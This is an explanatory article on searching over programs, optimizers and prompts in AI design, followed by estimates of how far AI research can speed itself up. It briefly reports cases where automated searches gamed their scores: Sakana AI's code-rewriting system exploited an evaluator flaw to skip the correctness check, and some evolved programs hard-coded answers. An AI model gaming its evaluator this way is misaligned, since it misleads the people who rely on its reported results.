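Relaxation can give a program's structure a gradient. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) attaches adjustable probabilities to every open choice in a program, such as which instruction to run or which memory slot to read. If an instruction is "add" with probability 0.6 and "subtract" with probability 0.4, and its inputs are 3 and 1, its output is 4 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Later instructions take these probabilities as input. The objective is the probability that the program gives the right outputs on a few examples, and backpropagation can differentiate it.

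Gaunt and colleagues then tested gradient descent and three kinds of solver on the same 12 small tasks. A constraint solver treats each example as a condition that the program must meet, and rules out whole groups of programs that cannot meet it. Sketch, one of these solvers, fills in the blanks of a partly written program.

| Method | Tasks solved, out of 12 (own count) |
|---|---|
| Sketch | 12 |
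| Z3, a general constraint solver | 8 |
| Integer linear programming | 8 |
| Gradient descent, best settings found | 6 |

The solvers had one attempt of up to four hours per task, while gradient descent had many random starts and settings. On one task, a circuit that adds three bits, the solver Z3 took 1.9 seconds. Gradient descent failed in all 2,400 runs, each of which took at least 35 times as long. With five times as much training, 3 of 2,400 runs succeeded.

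A simpler problem shows why descent gets stuck. In a ring of bits where one is fixed at 0 and every neighbouring pair must be equal, the only solution is all zeros. If a stretch of the ring drifts to 1 during training, the bit at each end of the stretch lies between a 0 and a 1, so moving it either way improves the match with one neighbour and worsens it with the other. It settles at a probability of 0.5, and the gradient is zero everywhere. The number of such traps grows exponentially with the length of the ring. Plain descent from random starts succeeded in 53 per cent of runs with 8 bits, 14 per cent with 16 and none with 32. Adding noise to the gradients and tuning the settings helped with rings of up to 64 bits, but nothing worked at 128.

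Gaunt and colleagues found that gradient descent succeeded more often when a circuit had more gates and wires than it needed, whereas larger problems slowed the solvers down. None of the methods, including the solvers, could find a program that merges two sorted lists, even in 40 hours. Solvers are hard to use for AI design mainly because they need a score expressed as logical conditions. Scoring a new optimizer means training a network with it, so the search has to run candidates and compare the results.

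### Random edits

Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used it to search for complete learning algorithms, with the same scheme that Real's earlier team had used for architectures. Each candidate has three functions, initially empty, which set up its memory, make a prediction and learn from the right answer. An edit inserts or deletes one instruction, changes one argument or rewrites a whole function at random. The instructions are chosen from 65 operations of high-school mathematics, which don't include taking derivatives.

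Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, random search found only one acceptable algorithm per 10 million tried. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient on that task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. In architecture search, by contrast, random search had come close to the best methods. Searching for such rare programs was practical because the tasks were tiny. One processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 algorithms per second, partly because the system skipped any candidate whose predictions matched those of an earlier one.

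When Real and colleagues scored candidate algorithms on 100 tasks whose data came from small random networks, evolution produced a two-layer network together with the backpropagation code to train it. On pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, the best evolved algorithm reached 84.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for a two-layer network tuned with the same total compute. It used two known techniques, normalised gradients and a form of weight averaging. Evolution also adapted to the length of training, developing a falling learning rate in all 30 experiments with short training runs and in 3 out of 30 with longer ones.

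Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found a practical optimiser by starting their search from a good program, AdamW, instead of an empty one. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. A check that ran no training repaired invalid programs and recognised duplicates, leaving 20,000 to 30,000 to score. Each took up to 20 minutes to score on a TPU, and the whole project took about 3,000 TPU-days. Random search and a search that changed only AdamW's constants both did clearly worse, though each had four times the compute.

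The search produced a program with several pointless steps, which the researchers cut down by hand to an optimizer called Lion. It keeps one running average m of the gradient g and uses only a sign:

- change in the weight = −η · [sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g) + λ·w]
- new m = 0.99·m + 0.01·g

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets how strongly the weight w shrinks towards zero. If m is 0.1 and g is −2, the sum inside the sign function is −0.11, so apart from the shrinkage, the weight rises by η. Apart from the shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion stores one number per weight, while Adam stores two.

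Lion raised the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet by up to 2 points, but its gains on language models were smaller. For models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in training loss between Lion and Adafactor, a hand-written optimizer, though the Lion models scored slightly higher on test tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, argues that whether a discovered rule works at full scale depends on how well the small search tasks match the gradients and scale of the real training run.

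### Edits by a language model

A language model can replace the random edits with informed ones. The loop then works as follows, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it for Google DeepMind's system:

1. A person writes the task description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. The system draws one or more good programs from a store and puts them into a prompt.
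3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The system compiles the new program and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best working programs go into the store, and the loop returns to step 2.

If the store kept only the top scorers, it would soon fill with near-copies of one program. Systems therefore keep several separate populations, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, for example the best short one and the best long one.

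The model's main advantage is that its proposals usually run. Chen and colleagues found that invalid programs overwhelmed a search that used random edits unless those programs were filtered out first. By contrast, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, reran 36 prompts that had led to a new best program, ten times each. In the median case, every resulting program ran and got a score. The programs were almost never identical to the original, but typically recovered about three-quarters of its score.

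The disadvantage is that each proposal takes money and time. At the rates Gideoni and colleagues report below for one such system, a proposal costs about 3 cents. If a model takes 10 seconds to write one, a single core in AutoML-Zero could test at least 20,000 random programs in that time. Random edits therefore make sense when scoring takes almost no compute, and a model is worth its price when scoring is slow, as it was for the learned rules that Goldie and colleagues compared.

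FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2023, applied the loop to open mathematical problems. People wrote most of the program, and the model rewrote one short function, such as a rule that ranks the points that could be added next. Its best-known result is on cap sets, which are collections of grid points with no three in a line. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known before had 496. It needed around a million proposals.

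AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, with stronger models that could edit whole files of hundreds of lines. It needed thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch needed millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about 75 per cent and beat it for about 20 per cent. Google also reported a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in its data centres, and a 23 per cent speed-up of one routine used to train its Gemini models, which shortened training by 1 per cent.

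AlphaEvolve's code is closed, so other groups built open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems with equal budgets. Work in 2026 has focused on reducing wasted proposals. *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks the model for several distinct programs in each reply, because a call that returns only one program is wasted if that program is bad. *OPTScientist* (2026) searches for optimizers in a language that restricts the types of data and operations a program may use. The restrictions reduce errors but still allow momentum and more elaborate mechanisms.

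### Evolving prompts

The same loop can edit prompts, which are also discrete. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves the prompts of a system built on language models without changing the models' weights. It runs the system on a few training questions and collects everything the system wrote, along with any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites one prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same questions, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and keeps it.

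The feedback gives much more information than a reward. A reward of 0 shows only that an answer failed, whereas an error message may identify the faulty line. GEPA also keeps prompts that do well on only some questions. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1 and 2, and prompt B solves only question 3. If GEPA always chose the prompt with the highest average score, it would never build on B. Instead, it picks each prompt in proportion to the number of questions on which that prompt is best, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and can still use what makes B work on question 3.

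Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6 per cent on average and by up to 20 per cent, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system. GRPO had 24,000 runs with Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters, which is few for reinforcement learning and enough for only 23 updates of 1,024 answers each. The run counts also exclude calls to the model that rewrites the prompts. The result is good evidence for prompt evolution when runs are expensive or the weights are unavailable, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, on which Agrawal and colleagues also tested GEPA. With millions of runs, reinforcement learning could plausibly overtake GEPA, because a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has.

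### What the loop adds to repeated sampling

A model that writes good programs might find them without evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests this with two simple methods. Plain sampling sends the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks the model for a batch of programs, then shows it a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and asks for another batch.

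They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same basic prompts and $20 per problem. The table shows five of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference. AlphaEvolve's budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
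|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

On the nine problems, plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling on six. Sequential sampling was better than plain sampling on four and worse on two. Showing the model its earlier programs therefore seems to help a little, while selecting them by score adds hardly anything at this budget. The evidence for any single problem is weak because ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each.

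The pattern held in other settings. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of hard scheduling and routing problems. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a later study of mathematical proofs in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Nobody has published such a comparison at the scale of AlphaEvolve's largest searches, which give it more time to build on its own discoveries.

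How the problem was set up mattered more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. With the earlier formulation, the methods had improved it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs with its usual expert advice, but in only one of three without it. A system with better hints can therefore look like a better search method.

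Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, each with 100 steps. Changing constants was the most common type of edit. Edits that changed the algorithm or brought in an outside software library were rarer, but more likely to raise the score. They then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only the constants, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. In one case, the full run reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. It is sensible to let the model search for structure, then tune the constants with a numerical optimiser.

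### The score decides what the search finds

These searches work best when a score is quick to compute and hard to game. The search for cap sets meets both conditions, since a short program can check that no three points in a set lie in a line. Speeding up code comes close. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports on a task in which its models speed up the code that trains a small AI model. One short run scores an attempt, so a model can try many ideas in a day. The score is trustworthy only if it also checks that the faster code trains an equally good model, because skipping some of the training would save time too. Anthropic tested its own models and reported the results itself. Success on this task is also weak evidence that such searches would work on problems such as designing a new architecture, where a reliable score may take a large training run.

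Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led the system to valid solutions.

A noisy score makes a search pick lucky candidates. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small model, and scored each design on about 100 answers. If 50 designs are equally good and each answers correctly half the time, their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the top scorer will look about 11 points better than it is. In the experiment, the designs from every automated search lost more than 10 points on new questions. Part of the loss came from harder questions, since a simple majority vote over repeated answers also lost about 5 points.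 The majority vote beat all of the designs. Scoring every candidate on a few answers and then retesting the top fifth on more fixed much of the problem, at about half the cost of testing every candidate thoroughly.

Overfitting can happen without any noise. When Real and colleagues scored AutoML-Zero's candidates on a single task, evolution produced programs with the answer hard-coded as fixed weights. Programs that learned their weights evolved only when there were many tasks. Chen and colleagues found that their optimizers' scores kept rising on small tasks while performance fell on a task about 500 times larger. This overfitting began early in half of their 50 runs. They therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, and only those that beat the baseline went on to tasks 100 times larger. Pelleriti and colleagues found the same problem in ALE-Bench, where two of the four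 systems overfitted the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

A search may also exploit a mistake in the evaluator. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that rewrote GPU code, with reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon found that one program with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original. The company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the check for correct results. A speed-up far beyond what the hardware allows is a warning sign, and a second evaluator, written separately and not used in the search, is a good safeguard.

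In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the score typically jumped a few times and then stalled. The best program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the budget went on branches that did not lead to it. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same branch, and this share grew during almost every run. Showing the model what it has already deleted might reduce the repetition, though the researchers did not test this. In the search that led to Lion, progress levelled off after about 300,000 programs, and restarting from the best program found so far raised the score further.

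## Estimating how much of AI design lies beyond gradients

Program search can improve anything that a computer can score, even if no one understands why the result works. The share of AI development that a computer can score therefore matters for an old dispute about whether AI progress must slow as AI systems become more complex.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published an essay in *MIT Technology Review* disputing the prediction that computers would soon overtake human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument that faster hardware is not enough without the right software. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that scientists were unlikely to reach the necessary understanding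 by 2045.

His reason was what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. In a passage that the blog post *The Complexity Brake* quotes, they argue that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Each advance therefore takes more effort than the last.

The same reasoning applies to artificial systems if better ones are harder to design. Suppose a team builds a system with twice its own ability, and the difficulty of a design grows with the square of the ability it aims for. The system can solve problems twice as hard as the team can, so it can design a successor with 2.8 times the team's ability. The next has 3.4 times the team's ability, and no later system exceeds 4 times. If difficulty grew only in proportion to ability, each system would be twice as able as the one before it.

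One reply to Paul Allen is that people can improve a system without understanding it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) pointed out that scanning technology already lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions Allen was criticising, also answered within days, complaining in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen's essay ignored the arguments in his own 2005 book.

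Gradient descent has since made this reply much stronger. Researchers built today's language models from scratch, mostly by running an optimiser that relies on no theory of intelligence.

The counterargument is that an optimiser works only on choices that have a gradient or a score that takes little compute. Somebody has to choose the architecture, the data and the objective before training starts. If those choices need real understanding, or a full training run each, they still slow progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They expect AI to speed up research most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where checking takes more resources, such as designing architectures.

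### Which choices have a usable gradient

AI developers make eight broad kinds of choice. The table gives the best available method for each and what one evaluation takes.

| Choice | Best available method | One evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Usable gradient, or a score-based estimate if answers are only right or wrong | One forward and backward pass |
| Training data | Repaired gradient, with an adjustable weight on each example | About five training runs for an exact meta-gradient, less with truncation |
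| Continuous settings, such as learning rates | Repaired gradient, or search on a small model | The same as for data, or one small training run |
| Update rules | Smoothed gradient, or scored search over programs | Seconds to about 20 minutes of small-scale training |
| Architecture | Scored search among known parts, human judgement for new ones | Several GPU-hours to a full training run |
| Code | Scored search | Seconds to minutes of running and testing |
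| Rewards | Human judgement | A training run, and people to read the model's answers |
| Research goals | Human judgement | Months or years, with no agreed score |

Rewards are near the bottom even though reinforcement learning routinely optimises them. A checker can score an answer within seconds, but, as in Qiu and colleagues' short-answer experiment, a high score does not mean that the checker rewards the right thing. To search over rewards, a developer needs a second, more trustworthy objective for judging the results. Driss and colleagues had a ranking of chatbots by human voters, but many goals have no equivalent.

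Choices can move up the table, as data selection did. It relied mostly on judgement and trial and error until better ways of computing meta-gradients, along with Engstrom and colleagues' test for metasmooth training routines, gave it a usable gradient.

### Three ways to count

The share of AI design beyond gradients ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on what is counted.

| What is counted | Share beyond a usable gradient (own calculation) |
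|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | About one in 7 million |
| Kinds of choice | 7 in 8, or 4 in 8 if repaired and smoothed gradients count as usable |
| Contribution to progress, 2012–2023 | All of the gain from better algorithms, or about 38 per cent of the gain from algorithms and extra compute together |

The count by adjustable numbers assumes a model with 7 billion weights and another 1,000 numbers and options that people or searches set. Even if every character in a 100,000-line code base, at 40 characters per line, counted as an adjustable number, the share set without gradients would be only 0.06 per cent. This count suits the reply to Allen and Greaves, but it treats the decision to use attention layers as no more important than a single weight inside one of them.

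The number of kinds of choice depends on how finely the list divides them, so a record of actual decisions is more informative. METR (2026) analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record reduced the time by about 4.4 per cent on average.

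Each record in this contest was a new version of the training code, so none of these decisions had a gradient of its own. But each could be scored in at most 45 minutes, so a search guided by scores could be applied to all of them.

METR's researcher, with help from an AI coding tool, also graded the ideas by how obvious they were. The top grade went to widely adopted new research, such as the Muon optimizer, which developers later used to train the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A new batch size schedule got a lower grade.

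### Where algorithmic progress came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence for the count by contribution in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000, and tried to trace that gain to particular changes.

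First they removed individual components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes, such as new activation functions and position encodings, saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains multiplied together would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an older LSTM, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold.

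They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold for an easy target loss to 29-fold for a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute developers typically used in 2023 gave the following breakdown. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
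| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% (own calculation) |
| Everything else measured | 2.6× | 12% (own calculation) |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The second row shows how a small test can mislead. A 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues explain that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but differ in efficiency at larger ones. More testing at the original scale would therefore not have exposed the mistake.

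People proposed all these changes and tested them by training models, so none came directly from gradients. But developers trained every model with gradients, and spent their growing compute on more gradient steps over more weights. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, compared with 4.3 for the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain. On that basis, gradient training could account for 62 per cent of the combined growth in orders of magnitude, and better algorithms for 38 per cent.

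These percentages depend on a long extrapolation. Anson Ho notes in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and that the paper extrapolates as far as 10²³. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers by 25 per cent, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and they ran no experiments on training data.

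Better data may account for much of the rest. Ho thinks both data quality and a few scale-dependent changes matter, though he is not sure the numbers add up. In small-scale experiments published in September 2026, researchers combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. These results are consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because transformers were already standard in 2019. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered text.

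If data has been the main source of gains since 2019, automated search could have found more of the recent progress than the 2012–2023 breakdown suggests. A developer can test a new filter by training on the filtered text. Collecting new kinds of data is harder to automate because someone has to decide what to collect before there is anything to score.

Any single figure for the speed of algorithmic progress should be treated with care. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency appears to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no growth. Three popular estimates agree that the required compute halves every six to eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues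 that this agreement is a coincidence, and that two of the estimates concern training while the third concerns running a finished model.

### What a fixed compute budget buys

Any choice that can be scored can in principle be searched, but whether the search is practical depends on how much compute each score takes. A final training run on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. At that ratio, a developer would have 6.48 million GPU-hours for experiments for each such run.

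The table shows how many candidates this budget can score and how many improvements to expect among them at three success rates. The lowest rate, one in 10 million, is about how often AutoML-Zero's random search found acceptable programs for its simplest task.

| One score takes | Candidates (own calculation) | Improvements if 1 in 10 million works | If 1 in 1,000 works | If 1 in 10 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
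| One second on one GPU | 23 billion | 2,300 | 23 million | 2.3 billion |
| One hour on one GPU | 6.5 million | 0.65 | 6,500 | 650,000 |
| A training run at 1% of full size | 900 | Almost 0 | 0.9 | 90 |
| A full training run | 9 | Almost 0 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

When scoring a proposal takes one second, even random edits produce thousands of improvements. If each test is a full training run, the budget is likely to yield an improvement only if about a tenth of the proposals work. People or AI systems therefore have to reject most bad ideas before testing, and understanding still helps them do this. Making proposals succeed ten times as often helps as much as cutting the compute per score to a tenth.

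The price of proposals matters too. Gideoni and colleagues paid about 3 cents per proposal for one system. At that rate, model-written proposals for all 6.5 million one-hour tests would cost about $190,000, compared with about $13 million for GPU time at an assumed $2 per hour, so it makes sense to pay for good proposals. For the 23 billion one-second tests, these proposals would cost $700 million, so random edits are the better choice.

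Developers can also test in stages. They could use the equivalent of four full runs to test 400 candidates at 1 per cent of full size, then use the remaining five runs to test the best five at full size. This lets them consider many more ideas, provided the small runs rank them correctly.

### Making more choices searchable

Small tests sometimes predict the results of large runs well. Muon came out of a contest in which training runs lasted minutes, and ELO improved learned optimizers on models far larger than those in its meta-training, though the benefit weakened at the largest size. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may look worse at small scale but better at large scale, and a search that relies on small tests would reject them.

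Testing at two small scales can catch some of these cases. According to Ho's essay, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the advantage by about 2.6. A developer who ran only the smaller test might prefer a rival design with a constant tenfold advantage over the LSTM, but one who ran both would see that the transformer's advantage was growing. The larger test takes only about 30 seconds on an H100 at peak speed. But two small tests would have missed the Chinchilla result, because the difference between the rules appeared only at larger sizes.

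Better proposals are the other way to enlarge the searchable share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by AI and by human researchers, in which the Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Anthropic's 2025 models. This is relevant to the choices that still rest on human judgement, though Anthropic was assessing its own model.

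The NanoGPT speedrun can be used to compare the cost of agents and people. In July METR (2026) estimated that each 1 per cent improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that this is about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR also defined an expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. It gave six models up to $10,000 of compute each and started them from a highly optimised record.

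The agents' horizons were in the low thousands of dollars. They could find inexpensive improvements but quickly ran out of good ideas, even on a task with a fast and reliable score. METR tested only older models, so newer ones may do better. Cunningham and colleagues list such diminishing returns among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration.

The choices a search cannot reach limit the overall gain, however good the search becomes. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a process whose total compute is the sum of two parts. If each part uses half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole process is only about twice as efficient. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

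### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The complexity brake has a modern counterpart in models of AI research, where better AI speeds up research but further progress gets harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses this balance as the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next, and if it is below 1, their effects fade. Fast progress does not prove that the ratio is above 1, because a lab with more productive researchers can advance quickly at any ratio.

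Cunningham and colleagues estimate the balance from data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any extra people or chips. They take the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last quantity at 6.5, so a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 0.065 index points. Research would therefore have to become more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive with each index point for the product to exceed 1.

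The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear gain, which works out to about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been increasing.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The next table gives the threshold for other rates, assuming research inputs still triple each year.

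| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 2× | 24% |
| 3× (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 10× | 7% |
| 50× | 4% |

Ho's best guess for software progress, including the later stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. At 10×, the estimated gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But that estimate assumes a fourfold gain over 16 points, which may be far too high. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Even a doubling over the same 16 points would be only 4 per cent per point, below the threshold at 10× a year. The feedback is therefore probably still too weak to sustain itself,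 though the margin is uncertain.

Compute could limit progress even if AI found better algorithms quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving it further adds nothing. They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation for why past algorithms worked best at scale. Compute was growing, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that would use it. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different ones.

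Labs might also replace experiments with more thinking, but the evidence on this is weak. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI labs from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for compute. Both also co-authored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI labour is becoming more important.

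Data is another possible limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but probably not stop it. Cunningham and colleagues add that more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so these limits are not fixed. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

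In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of AI's role in its research. The company rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a weakness. The index also measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much Claude speeds up research. If that 26 per cent took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

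AI also speeds up much of the other work, but new bottlenecks appear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Tests can check whether code runs correctly, but reviewers also look for things that have no automatic score, such as whether a change is worth making.
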